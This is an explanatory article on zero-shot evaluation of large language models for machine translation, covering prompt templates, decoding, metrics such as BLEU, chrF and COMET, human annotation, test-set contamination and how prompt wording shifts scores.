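# Zero-shot evaluation of large language models on translation: what it measures and where it misleads

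## How a zero-shot translation test works

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Until the early 2020s, the usual tool was a system that learned from pairs of translated sentences and could only translate. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of writing, now do much of this work. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside teams in the field's main yearly comparison used such a model in 2025.

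Zero-shot evaluation is the simplest way to measure how well a language model translates. The evaluator gives the model an instruction and a source text, with no example translations and no extra training for the test, and scores its translation.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Older papers on translation use the term differently. In 2017 Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google trained a single network on several language pairs, then had it translate between two languages it had never seen paired in training. A network trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish, for instance, could translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish. They called this zero-shot translation, where "zero" referred to the number of training examples for that language pair.

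For language models, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples, a usage that spread with OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2025), a survey of translation with language models, writes a zero-shot translation as Ŷ = f(prompt, X), where X is the source text and f is the model. A few-shot translation is Ŷ = f(prompt, {(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)}, X), where each (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) is a sample text with its translation. Neither formula restricts the training data. A model that translates German zero-shot has very probably read plenty of German next to its English translation, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) traces the ability to such incidental exposure.

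The models tested differ in their training. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in a chatbot, has had further training in carrying out requests. A translation-specialised model, such as Tencent's recent Hy-MT3, has had further training mainly on translation, often with one fixed form of prompt. Five of the six sample prompts in *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) have nearly the same Chinese wording, which tells the model to translate the following text into a given language and output only the result, without explanation.

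### Why leave the examples out?

Evaluators use zero-shot prompts mostly because ordinary users do. Someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot rarely supplies five example translations first. Few-shot testing also needs good translations for every language pair, which are hard to find for low-resource languages, and each example lengthens every prompt. Five examples, each as long as the source text, make the input about six times as long. Without examples, testing can be inexpensive. Kocmi and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-4.1 over their main test set at about $32.

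Evaluators could also disagree at length about which examples to include in the prompt. Gain and colleagues cite research in which a single poor example severely damaged the translation, particularly when it was the only one in the prompt. Dropping the examples removes this disagreement but creates a similar one about how to word the instruction.

### One sentence from start to finish

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its annotation software with the opening of a German sentence, "Die sehr hungrige Raupe schlüpfte" ("The very hungry caterpillar hatched"), and three English versions of it.

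The evaluator first puts the sentence into a prompt template, a fixed wording with slots for the source language, the target language and the source text. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), from a team at the University of Amsterdam, contains a typical one. It opens "Please translate the following text from German to English", followed by an instruction to put one translation on the first line and nothing after it. Next come the label "German:" with the sentence and the label "English:" with a blank. A system message before this prompt assigns the model the role of a professional translator and forbids explanations. (The team then requests a second, better version, which this example omits.) Templates can be much shorter, such as one reproduced by Gain and colleagues that has only the two language labels and the source text.

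Next, software wraps the filled prompt in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the system message ends, where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply should start. Users never see these markers. Each model family has its own set, and an instruction-tuned model was trained on them throughout its later training. A base model usually gets the prompt without a template.

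The model then produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the program draws each token from the model's own probabilities. As T falls, more of the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and at T = 0 the program always takes that token. The WMT25 organisers chose zero so that a second run should give the same output as the first.

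Extraction is the step that separates the translation from everything else in the model's reply. If the reply is just "The hungry caterpillar hatched.", there is nothing to remove. But if the model opens with a line like "Sure, here is the translation:", a program that keeps only the first line will discard the translation. Base models often keep writing after the translation is complete, so evaluators commonly cut the reply at the first line break. *TransClean* (2026), an analysis of more than 790,000 translation outputs from language models, distinguishes 12 recurring kinds of clutter.

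The evaluator scores the extracted text, repeats the process for every segment in the test set, and averages the scores. A segment may be a sentence, but at WMT25 it was a passage of roughly 100 words, and the organisers' script submitted whole documents at once. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, the script resubmitted the paragraphs separately. GPT-4.1 handled 97.1% of the material as whole documents, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, handled only 27.1% that way. So some models translated with far more context than others, even though the same script was used for all of them.

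The last step is to rank the systems. In the human scores for English to Ukrainian, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 90.3, and Algharb and Wenyiil, two competition entries built on the open model Qwen 3, averaged 90.0 and 89.5. Kocmi and colleagues gave all three the same rank range, 1 to 3, because a segment-by-segment comparison found no significant difference among them. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard check on whether paired differences could be due to chance.

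### How the score is computed

Many automatic measures compare the output with a reference, which is a translation written or corrected by a human. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Evaluators normally pool these counts over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores.

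chrF counts character sequences instead, usually from one to six characters long and with the spaces taken out. Precision, P, is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. Each is an average over the six lengths, and the two combine as

chrF = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R), with b = 2

The choice of b = 2 treats recall as twice as important as precision. Evaluators usually multiply the result by 100. With "The very hungry caterpillar hatched." as the reference, the three versions from Zouhar and colleagues (each closed with a full stop) come out like this:

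| Output | P | R | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hungry caterpillar hatched. | 0.92 | 0.79 | 81.6 |
| The very hungry caterpillar ate. | 0.87 | 0.75 | 77.5 |
| The famished larva hatched. | 0.37 | 0.27 | 28.9 |

The translation in which the caterpillar eats instead of hatching scores far above the "famished larva" version, which is loose but describes the right event. A single short sentence exaggerates the problem, because such scoring errors partly cancel out over hundreds of segments. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs. The WMT25 organisers used chrF++ as their only automatic measure for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that the newer metrics work for those languages.

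Most of those newer metrics are neural networks. The COMET family, for example, consists of networks trained to predict human quality scores for translations, typically from the source, the output and the reference. Quality estimation metrics such as CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, take only the source and the output, so evaluators can use them where no human translation exists.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a translation. The WMT25 organisers used the GEMBA-ESA judging prompt with two models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, and gave neither the reference translation. In Zheng and colleagues' TransRubric method, the judge lists each problem with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. The published figure is the mean of the two judges' scores, and an empty output counts as zero.

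All of these approximate human judgments, which come in several formats. In Direct Assessment, an annotator gives each translation a single number. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an expert marks every error with a category and a severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. These penalties make the WMT25 scores for Japanese to Chinese negative, from −3.5 for the human translation down to −18.3 for the weakest system that people assessed. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise in which the annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categories, and then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100.

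Zouhar and colleagues have since revised ESA so that the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side. They also added descriptions to the scale. A score of 85 or more means the text needs little or no proofreading, while 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision. In their trial, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds.

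Human scoring is slow. For English to Japanese alone, WMT25 collected 7,182 ESA judgments at an average of 89.2 seconds each, or roughly 178 hours. The organisers could not have people score every entry in every language pair, so they combined several automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per pair for human assessment.

### The test texts

FLORES is a public set of sentences taken from English Wikimedia pages and translated by professionals into some 200 languages. Since every sentence exists in every language, any language can serve as source or target. Zheng and colleagues tested 33 languages in all 33 × 32 = 1,056 directions. Whenever the source language is not English, the model is translating a translation, which tends to be plainer than text that someone wrote in that language. The best-known version, FLORES-200, has been public since 2022, so it could have turned up in training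 data. The set also keeps changing. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data Initiative* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a call for contributions to three open datasets, including FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-200. The call brought in seven extensions or revisions.

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, instead gathers new texts for each round. For 2025, the organisers collected material including news articles from February of that year, social media threads from March and April, transcripts of online videos, and fiction. They chose recent material to limit overlap with training data and used only texts originally written or spoken in the source language. For news, speech and social media, they also used a model to predict how hard each text would be to translate, and kept the documents predicted to be hardest.

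WMT's requirements have also changed. WMT (2025) supplied a translation brief for each domain, for use in prompts. WMT (2026) announced that in the next round every sample would have its own instruction, such as to follow a glossary or use a formal tone, and warned that ignoring it would count as a translation error. A zero-shot score on such a test partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

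### What else moves the score

A model's ability to translate is one influence on the number at the end. There are at least seven others:

1. What the model read in training, which includes translated text in general and perhaps the test sentences themselves.
2. The wording of the prompt.
3. How well the prompt template and chat template match the format of the model's own training.
4. Extraction, when the reply contains more than the translation.
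5. The metric, along with the quality of the reference if it needs one.
6. Anything the evaluator adds to the bare request, such as examples, detailed instructions, or time for the model to reason before it answers.
7. Chance, in the choice of texts and of the people who judge them.

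## What the model has already seen

A translation test counts as zero-shot if the prompt contains no example translations, regardless of what the model saw in training. Models have often seen millions of translations. Some were already on the web and were collected by accident, while developers added others to improve translation. Sometimes the training data also contains the test sentences with their reference translations, in which case the score partly measures memory.

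### Translations picked up by accident

Researchers were surprised that early large language models could translate, since nobody had deliberately trained them to. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) looks for an explanation in the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in 2022.

They first ran a program that labels every token with its language. It flagged any passage with long enough runs of both English and one of the 44 other languages they studied. About 1.4% of the passages qualified, and most of those contained no translation. The researchers read 100 of the English–French ones. In 55, the two languages appeared together for reasons unrelated to translation: a French title in a bibliography, people switching languages in a chat, or unrelated texts on one web page. Another 20 contained translations, 20 had looser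 matches such as summaries, and 5 were mistakes by the program.

To count the translations, Briakou and colleagues split the flagged passages into sentences and converted each sentence into a vector, using a neural network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, whatever the language. They counted two sentences in different languages as a translated pair if the vectors were close enough and the sentences passed some further filters. Only 0.34% of passages had such a pair, but PaLM's training data was so large that this came to more than 30 million pairs. Each of the 44 languages had at least thousands of pairs, so they concluded that none of the languages was "truly zero-shot". The pairs were also good. A conventional French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from WMT's standard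 data.

"Searching for Needles in a Haystack" (Briakou et al., 2023) compares smaller versions of PaLM trained with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up about 0.5% of the training examples and were replaced with other bilingual text. For zero-shot translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing these passages lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1, but an 8-billion-parameter model's only from 24.0 to 22.2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained almost entirely on English still scored 17.3, although it could translate only languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text had probably slipped past the filters, and the larger model seems to have made better use of it.

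Results from two model sizes are only weak evidence that accidental translations matter little for a big enough model. Both sizes also trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar experiment on more recent web data. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, and varied only how they treated the roughly 2% of documents that contained two languages.

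| Bilingual documents in the training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| All | 22.3 |
| None | 9.8 |
| Only translations | 20.2 |
| Only text that mixes languages without translating | 12.4 |

The translations that nearly restored the score made up about 14% of the bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3% of all the text, which is close to the share in PaLM's data. They came from sources like doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings.

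The models trained without bilingual documents failed in two ways. When asked for German, they produced it only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the models trained on everything. Otherwise they mostly repeated the English, which is an example of off-target output, a reply in a language other than the one requested. When they did write German, they lost details. In one sentence about a man who is a hero to "his kids and his wife", the kids became "Familie" (family).

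Shao and colleagues put five example translations in each prompt, so these are not zero-shot scores. If anything, that makes the result more striking, because the model often failed even though the examples showed it which language to write. But the experiment covers only small models and three large European languages.

### The order matters too

Developers no longer have to rely on bilingual text that ends up in the training data by accident, because machine translation can now produce enough of it for pretraining. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English web documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili, using about 150 billion tokens per language. Some models received each document and its translation at unrelated points in training, while others received the two back to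 back.

Three English–French models were trained on the same collection of documents for 120 billion tokens. The model trained on separated documents scored 19.25 BLEU, and the one trained on paired documents scored 14.23. The third, trained on pairs for the first 100 billion tokens and separated documents for the last 20 billion, scored 34.03. For Swahili, the same schedule produced a score of 13.18, compared with 9.07 for separated documents throughout and 1.54 for the reverse order. Training on pairs alone was also erratic, with the English–French model falling to 0.24 BLEU at 80 billion tokens and later recovering.

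*Just Go Parallel* (2025), by Muhammad Reza Qorib, Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng, reports what looks like the opposite result. They put all the translated text at the start of training, and the model lost its ability to translate between English and Chinese once that text ran out. The results may differ because of what came after the translated text. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the final stage was short and still included every document in both languages, though not side by side.

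Even with an exact count of the translations in a model's training data, we could not predict how well it would translate. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company has that count.

### Models trained to translate

Translation-specialised models start from an ordinary language model and add some combination of three kinds of training:

- In continued pretraining, the model goes on predicting the next token, but in a new mixture of text that usually includes many translations.
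- In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from requests paired with good answers.
- In preference training or reinforcement learning, it learns from judgments of quality, often of its own translations, and becomes more likely to produce the better ones.

Tower, released in 2024 by the translation company Unbabel and academic partners, is Meta's Llama 2 with further pretraining on 20 billion tokens, about a third of them translated text, followed by fine-tuning on translation-related requests. Its successor, Tower+, added preference training and reinforcement learning. For TranslateGemma, from early 2026, Google skipped the further pretraining. It fine-tuned its general model Gemma 3 on a mixture of human and machine translations, then used reinforcement learning with automatic quality metrics as the reward.

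There is good evidence that when continued pretraining improves translation, the gain comes mainly from the translated sentences in the training data. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build a Southeast Asian language model, replaced the Southeast Asian side of its translated sentences with ordinary text in those languages and changed nothing else. The score for translation out of English fell from 31.12 to 22.03, and the score for translation into English fell from 38.04 to 23.19.

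Tencent uses all three kinds. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), by its Hunyuan team, describes continued pretraining on monolingual and translated text, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model produces a group of outputs, and a second language model scores them for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural fit and readability. Training then favours the outputs that scored higher than the rest of their group. The 1.8-billion-parameter version also learned from the 7-billion one. The smaller model translated about a million texts itself, and training moved its probability for each token towards the larger model's.

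Cohere's recipe has five steps and no separate stage of continued pretraining. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, give the model's score after each one, on the WMT25 test set with an LLM judge, averaged over 14 languages:

| After this step | Score |
|---|---|
| Broad fine-tuning, including new languages | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning focused on translation | 76.2 |
| Preference training | 80.1 |
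| Reinforcement learning | 80.0 |
| Short second round of preference training | 81.8 |

The preference training used pairs of translations that differed in quality. The model wrote a draft, a second model marked the errors and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The draft served as the worse example and the corrected version as the better one. Cohere discarded drafts without errors because there was nothing to learn from them. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but made translation worse for a few low-resource languages, where the LLM judge supplying the reward was weak. The last training step reversed much of that decline.

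The score rose by more than ten points from the first step to the last, and an evaluator could label any of the five models' scores "zero-shot".

### Specialised and general models in one table

Developers often list such models next to general ones. Cohere compared North Small Translate with Command A+, its own general model, which has the same foundation and number of parameters. On the WMT26 test set, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the specialised model scored 83.6 and the general one 76.5, even though Command A+ had the advantage of reasoning before it answered. Cohere ran this test itself, and its paper discloses that the lead author helps organise the WMT task. Cohere describes the set-up as "clean zero-shot", which is accurate for the prompts.

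Since the two models share a foundation, most of that seven-point gap probably comes from what Cohere did to them afterwards. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between them, but it can't show which foundation is better at languages, because both models have the same one. Comparisons between different companies' models mix these two questions together, and the specialised model may also expect a particular prompt format.

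The gap also depends on the test. On WMT24++, an older set that Cohere scored with a neural metric, Command A+ was slightly ahead, 81.0 to 80.6. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere think the best systems have mostly solved that set.

Rankings from independent human evaluation can also differ from automatic ones. In Kocmi and colleagues' report on WMT25, the specialised system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Human annotators ranked it considerably below the top systems and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, best overall. A developer who uses automatic scores to train or select a model may end up with one whose scores overstate how well it translates.

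Specialisation can also weaken abilities that an ordinary translation score does not measure. Stap's thesis reports that fine-tuning models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on translated text improved general translation quality. The fine-tuning also made the models worse at most of the other abilities tested, which included following requests for formal or informal language, adapting to a specialised field from a few examples, translating whole documents and avoiding literal translations of idioms. The decline began with as few as 18,000 training examples. Mixing in ordinary monolingual text preserved more of these abilities and also gave better translations overall.

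### When the test itself leaks

Contamination means the training data contains test sentences or their translations. It differs from the exposure described so far because a memorised translation helps only with that one sentence.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of contamination by introducing it on purpose. They first searched the training data for their test sentences and dropped any they found from the tests. They then trained two clean models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens, of which 5% were translated text. Finally, they resumed training from saved checkpoints of these models, with test material from WMT23 mixed in.

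They leaked the source text alone, the reference alone, or both together in the format of the test prompt. They placed this material early, in the middle, late, or evenly throughout training, and showed it to the model once, 10 times or 100 times.

When test sentences leaked into the training data together with their reference translations, scores rose by up to about 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and up to 30 in the larger, 8-billion-parameter model. On average, the increase was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Leaking only the sources or only the references changed scores slightly, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them.

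A test pair is also a good piece of training data, so some of the gain could have been real. To separate the two, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on WMT24, which they had not leaked. If C is the contaminated model's score and B the clean model's score on the same test, the false part of the gain is roughly

(C₂₃ − B₂₃) − (C₂₄ − B₂₄)

This difference averaged as much as 26 BLEU points across the languages when both sides of a translation pair had leaked, but it was negligible when only one side had. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from memorization.

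The timing of a leak also had a large effect. In one German-to-English case with 100 copies, an early leak raised the score by about 70 points, and about 40 of those points remained after another 100,000 training steps. Leaks spread evenly over training usually had the most lasting effect, and developers commonly shuffle their data, which spreads leaks in this way. Placing the source and the reference separately in the training data weakened the effect but did not remove it.

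Leaked test pairs also do little to raise the score unless the model has trained on other text in the language. The researchers deliberately left Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba out of the training data, except for leaked test pairs. Even 100 copies raised the Wolof score only from 1.5 to 1.8 BLEU.

Each experiment ran only once, because repeating them with different random starting points would have cost too much. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have. If the effect of contamination keeps growing with model size, it would inflate those systems' scores even more, but nobody has run the same experiment at that scale.

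### Why FLORES is more exposed than WMT

Any large web crawl is likely to include many of the Wikimedia sentences that FLORES uses as source text. The translations are easy to download, in files where the same line holds the same sentence in every language, so a developer who collects translated text can easily pick up the complete pairs.

The search by Kocyigit and colleagues removed 900 of 3,036 FLORES examples (30%), but only 681 of 10,172 from WMT23 (7%). The FLORES matches were probably on the English side, since the examples were in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, and 300 English sentences matching once per language would give 900. If so, these were one-sided leaks, which are fairly harmless. Leaked pairs are a bigger worry for FLORES, and the search provides little evidence of how common they are in other companies' data.

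WMT's timetable helps protect it from contamination. For the 2026 round, WMT scheduled the source texts for release on June 18 and set a translation deadline of July 2, and it planned to collect the output of commercial models in the same two weeks. A model's training data could have included a source article published online before then, but the reference translations were not public, so there was no source-reference pair to memorise.

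WMT's test sets don't fully protect against prior exposure. For WMT25's Japanese fiction, the organisers used two stories from 1938 and 1942 because they wanted texts in the public domain. The protection also doesn't last, because the test sets become public after each round and WMT recommends using old ones to develop new systems. Cohere used WMT25 to track its model through five training steps, so it could not treat that set as untouched, even if no sentence from it entered the training data. For the final comparison, it switched to WMT26, which came out after the model was finished. Anyone who tests a newer model on WMT26 will have to check whether the model's training or development involved that set.

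### What detection can establish

The most direct check is to search the training data. Kocyigit and colleagues looked for matching sequences of eight tokens and counted an example as contaminated if the longest match covered more than 70% of its source or its reference. A match is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but the search can miss paraphrases and slightly different spellings. Outsiders usually cannot run this search because most companies keep their training data private.

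Other methods examine the model's behaviour. One checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a text, as it tends to do with text it has trained on. Another compares the probability of a test file in its original order with that of shuffled versions. If the original order is clearly more probable, the model has probably trained on the file, since the order is otherwise arbitrary.

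Both detection methods have trouble with translation. High probability doesn't show that a model has seen a reference, because a good translator should assign high probability to a good reference anyway. The order test works only if the model trained on the file with its order intact, so it could miss sentences scattered over many web pages. Neither method shows how many points too high the score is. Comparing scores on an old test set and a new one comes closer to that, but the new one may be harder. Fresh texts avoid most of these problems, so they are a better remedy than detection for anyone who can afford the translators.

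### Does it matter how the model learned?

The best defence of the zero-shot label is that users do not care how the model learned to translate. Someone with a German letter wants a good English version, whether the model learned from Airbnb listings or from a year of dedicated training at Tencent. Human translators study translations too, and people do not value their work less for it.

This argument is convincing for accidental exposure and deliberate training, because both also help the model translate the next letter. It does not justify contamination, which raises the test score but does almost nothing to improve the translation of that letter.

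The defence also fails when people use a zero-shot score to argue that a model generalises to languages or tasks it never trained on. Tencent's Hy-MT2, which covered 38 languages, shows how wrong that inference can be. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.5 out of 100 on FLORES-200 for translation between Chinese and 32 other major languages, but only 37.8 between Chinese and 64 lower-resource languages outside its coverage.

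*Hy-MT3* extended the coverage to 102 languages, including those 64, on which the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose 50 points to 88.4. Its score on the major languages rose less than six points, so most of the improvement on the 64 probably came from the added coverage. Tencent reported these scores using its own LLM-based metric, but such a large increase is hard to attribute to the metric. The scores before and after are both zero-shot.

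Models do generalise to some extent. The 30-billion-parameter version of Hy-MT2 reached 63.9 on the same 64 languages without covering them, though its general pretraining may well have included some. Stap varied the number of languages in fine-tuning and tested the models in 132 translation directions, including pairs absent from fine-tuning. The models trained on the widest range of languages did best, even on pairs that the more specialised models had trained on. The benefit levelled off beyond a certain number of languages.

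Claims that a model can pick up a task without any training in it face the same difficulty. PaLM's translations looked like evidence for this until Briakou and colleagues found the 30 million translation examples in its training data. Supporting such a claim requires knowing what was in the training data, which a zero-shot score doesn't show.

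## How the wording of the prompt changes the score

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same sentences and get different scores because they worded the request differently. There is no standard wording. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts at WMT that range from "Translate into" and the name of the language to longer instructions about nuance, grammar and cultural sensitivities. The wording often makes little difference, but in one comparison of six templates it changed GPT-4o's score by 40 points.

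### The parts of a prompt

Some prompts contain no instruction at all. The shortest one that Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, tested has only labels:

```
{source language}: {source text}
{target language}:
```

The last line is a cue. A label with nothing after it makes a translation the likeliest continuation, which suits a base model. A plain request has an instruction but no cue:

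```
Translate the following text from {source language} to {target language}.
{source text}
```

Many prompts combine the two:

```
Translate this from {source language} to {target language}:
{source language}: {source text}
{target language}:
```

A prompt can label the languages with full names or codes, and codes are riskier. *FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano, used codes in prompts such as "EN: What is your name? FIL:". SeaLLMs 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, replied "My name is Fil", answering the question instead of translating it.

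Longer prompts add a role, a brief and rules about the reply. The prompt that Kocmi and colleagues wrote for WMT25 first assigns the model the role of a professional translator for the language pair. It then names the region where people will use the translation and gives a brief describing what the translation should be like and what it is for. The brief depends on the kind of text. For social media posts, it includes instructions not to reproduce spelling mistakes and to leave hashtags as they are. For transcribed speech, it includes an instruction to fix transcription errors. The prompt also requires the model to return only the translation, without commentary, and to keep the original paragraph breaks.

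The role and the brief are meant to improve the translation. Without a brief, the prompt doesn't specify whether to keep a typo in the source text, and the model can lose points for handling it the wrong way. The rule about commentary and the final cue mostly affect the format of the reply, so that a program can extract the translation.

The prompt also has to be in some language, usually English, even when neither the source nor the target is.

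### Six templates, one model

*Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation* (Zhang, Haddow and Birch, 2023) is an early comparison of prompt templates. It tested GLM-130B, a base model trained mainly on Chinese and English, and averaged COMET scores over six language pairs. A simple English template worked best overall, although Chinese templates could help with translation into Chinese.

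Miranda and colleagues later tried six of these templates on GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model. They scored the output with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the table, a slash marks a line break, and the last three columns are for translation from English into Filipino or Tagalog.

| Template | Cebuano to English, short sentences | Short sentences | News | Health texts |
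|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: text / Target: | 33.8 | 51.9 | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| text / Target: | 41.8 | 50.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 |
| text / Translate to Target: | 42.9 | 52.9 | 56.3 | 60.5 |
| text / Translate from Source to Target: | 35.6 | 55.3 | 57.4 | 61.5 |
| Source: text / Translate to Target: | 39.8 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 31.0 |
| Source: text / Translate from Source to Target: | 44.4 | 18.6 | 17.5 | 19.7 |

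The last three columns show a pattern, although Miranda and colleagues saw no clear one. The two worst templates put a label before the source text and an instruction after it. Removing only the label from the bottom template raises the news score from 17.5 to 57.4. But the same change lowers the Cebuano score from 44.4 to 35.6, so removing the label does not always help.

The label more likely lowers GPT-4o's score by changing the form of its replies than by removing most of its ability to translate Filipino. When Miranda and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4o's failures, they classed 47 as excess text, 34 as failures to follow the instruction, such as answering in the wrong language, and 19 as invented content. Adding a single example translation to the prompt raised the news score for the top template from 39.0 to 57.1, about the same as the best template scored without an example. The example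 probably helped by showing what a reply should look like, since one sentence pair can't teach a model much Filipino.

The template at the top of the table is the default in LightEval, the evaluation software behind FilBench. Miranda and colleagues used it for all 27 models to keep the scores comparable with other benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 19 points lower on news with this template than with the best one. The team tested the other templates only on GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show whether a different default would have changed the ranking.

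### Spelling mistakes and slang

Researchers usually write their prompts carefully, but the people who use the models often don't. Schmidtová and colleagues measured how much this matters. They started from four prompts that teams had used at WMT24:

- the plain request above
- the combination of instruction and labels above
- a request for a very literal translation with no explanations
- a prompt divided by headings into an instruction, an input and a response

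They added the labels-only prompt as a baseline and left it undamaged, since it has no wording to misspell.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, EuroLLM and TowerInstruct. They used 500 segments for each language pair (Czech–Ukrainian, German–English and English–Chinese) and scored the output with chrF and COMET.

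The researchers altered the four prompts in seven ways. Some versions had common spelling mistakes ("Tranzlate dhiss from"), and others had English words spelled as a foreign learner might hear them ("Translejt de following lajn"). Others used simplified or casual phrasing, such as "change lang". They also combined spelling mistakes with simplified phrasing to imitate a learner, and with casual phrasing to imitate a lazy user. As a control, they added random typing errors. They left the language names and the source text unchanged in every version.

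The choice of prompt affected the score more than most of the realistic errors in the prompt did. A weak prompt without errors could score lower than a better prompt with a few. The labels-only prompt did reasonably well, trailing the best prompts but beating some good ones that contained many errors. No prompt was best for every model.

To compare the kinds of error, Schmidtová and colleagues measured how similar each damaged prompt was to the original, then correlated this similarity with translation quality. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the prompt became less similar to the original. The correlation averaged 0.77 for random errors, 0.75 for phonetic spelling, 0.49 for common spelling mistakes, 0.44 for casual phrasing and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. The lazy user had a higher correlation, 0.65, than either common spelling mistakes or casual phrasing alone.

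Short prompts were more robust. Across all error types, the correlation was 0.24 for the plain request and 0.42 for the version with labels, compared with 0.70 and 0.76 for the two longer prompts. Simplifying the plain request tended to improve the translations.

These correlations measure how steadily the score falls, not how far, so even a one-point drop can produce a high correlation. The random errors also covered a wider range, up to every character in the wording, while the common spelling mistakes stopped at a rate of 40%. A wider range tends to raise a correlation, so the order of the error types is less certain than it looks.

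Schmidtová and colleagues also read samples of the output. A model's translation usually stayed much the same when the prompt got worse, and the score fell because of the text around it, such as a repeated source sentence or a line announcing the translation. GPT-4o-mini was an exception because it added less text and varied its translations more, so a lower score was more likely to mean a worse translation. Heavily damaged prompts also led every model to reply in the wrong language more often, which is a failure even if a human reads the output.

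Even when no human could read the rest of the prompt, legible language names and source text were often enough for the models to produce a translation. EuroLLM repeated one such prompt and then gave a German translation. Llama 3.1 replied that another was a Caesar cipher and decoded it as "Fantastical life line gone".

### One language or several

A prompt can also ask for translations into several languages at once. Arcan (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation*, calls this the scope of the prompt. He used the 1,012 English sentences of a FLORES test set to test three models small enough to run on a home computer. Each prompt asked for either a single language or a whole family (five Romance languages or four Germanic ones). For a family, the model had to return the translations as JSON, a data format, with each one in its own labelled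 field.

The table gives the average BLEU score across the languages in each family, with no examples in the prompt. The last column gives the share of sentences for which the model returned every language in the family.

| Family | Model | One language per prompt | Whole family per prompt | Complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Llama 3.2 3B | 29.0 | 19.5 | 91% |
| Romance | Mistral | 19.0 | 27.9 | 99% |
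| Romance | Qwen2.5 14B | 28.6 | 31.9 | 99% |
| Germanic | Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Germanic | Mistral | 14.6 | 23.7 | 99% |
| Germanic | Qwen2.5 14B | 19.1 | 25.7 | 96% |

Llama, the smallest model, ranks first in both families when the prompt asks for one language and last when it asks for several. An evaluator who tried only one kind of prompt would pick a different winner depending on which kind it was.

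Llama's BLEU score on the Germanic languages fell to 0.9 mostly because the model didn't return all the translations the prompt asked for. The BLEU calculation probably counted the missing translations as empty lines, although Arcan describes the family scores as covering only the translations that a model produced. A BLEU score that low doesn't fit with the COMET score for the same output, which was 0.79, not far below the 0.82 that Llama averaged with separate prompts.

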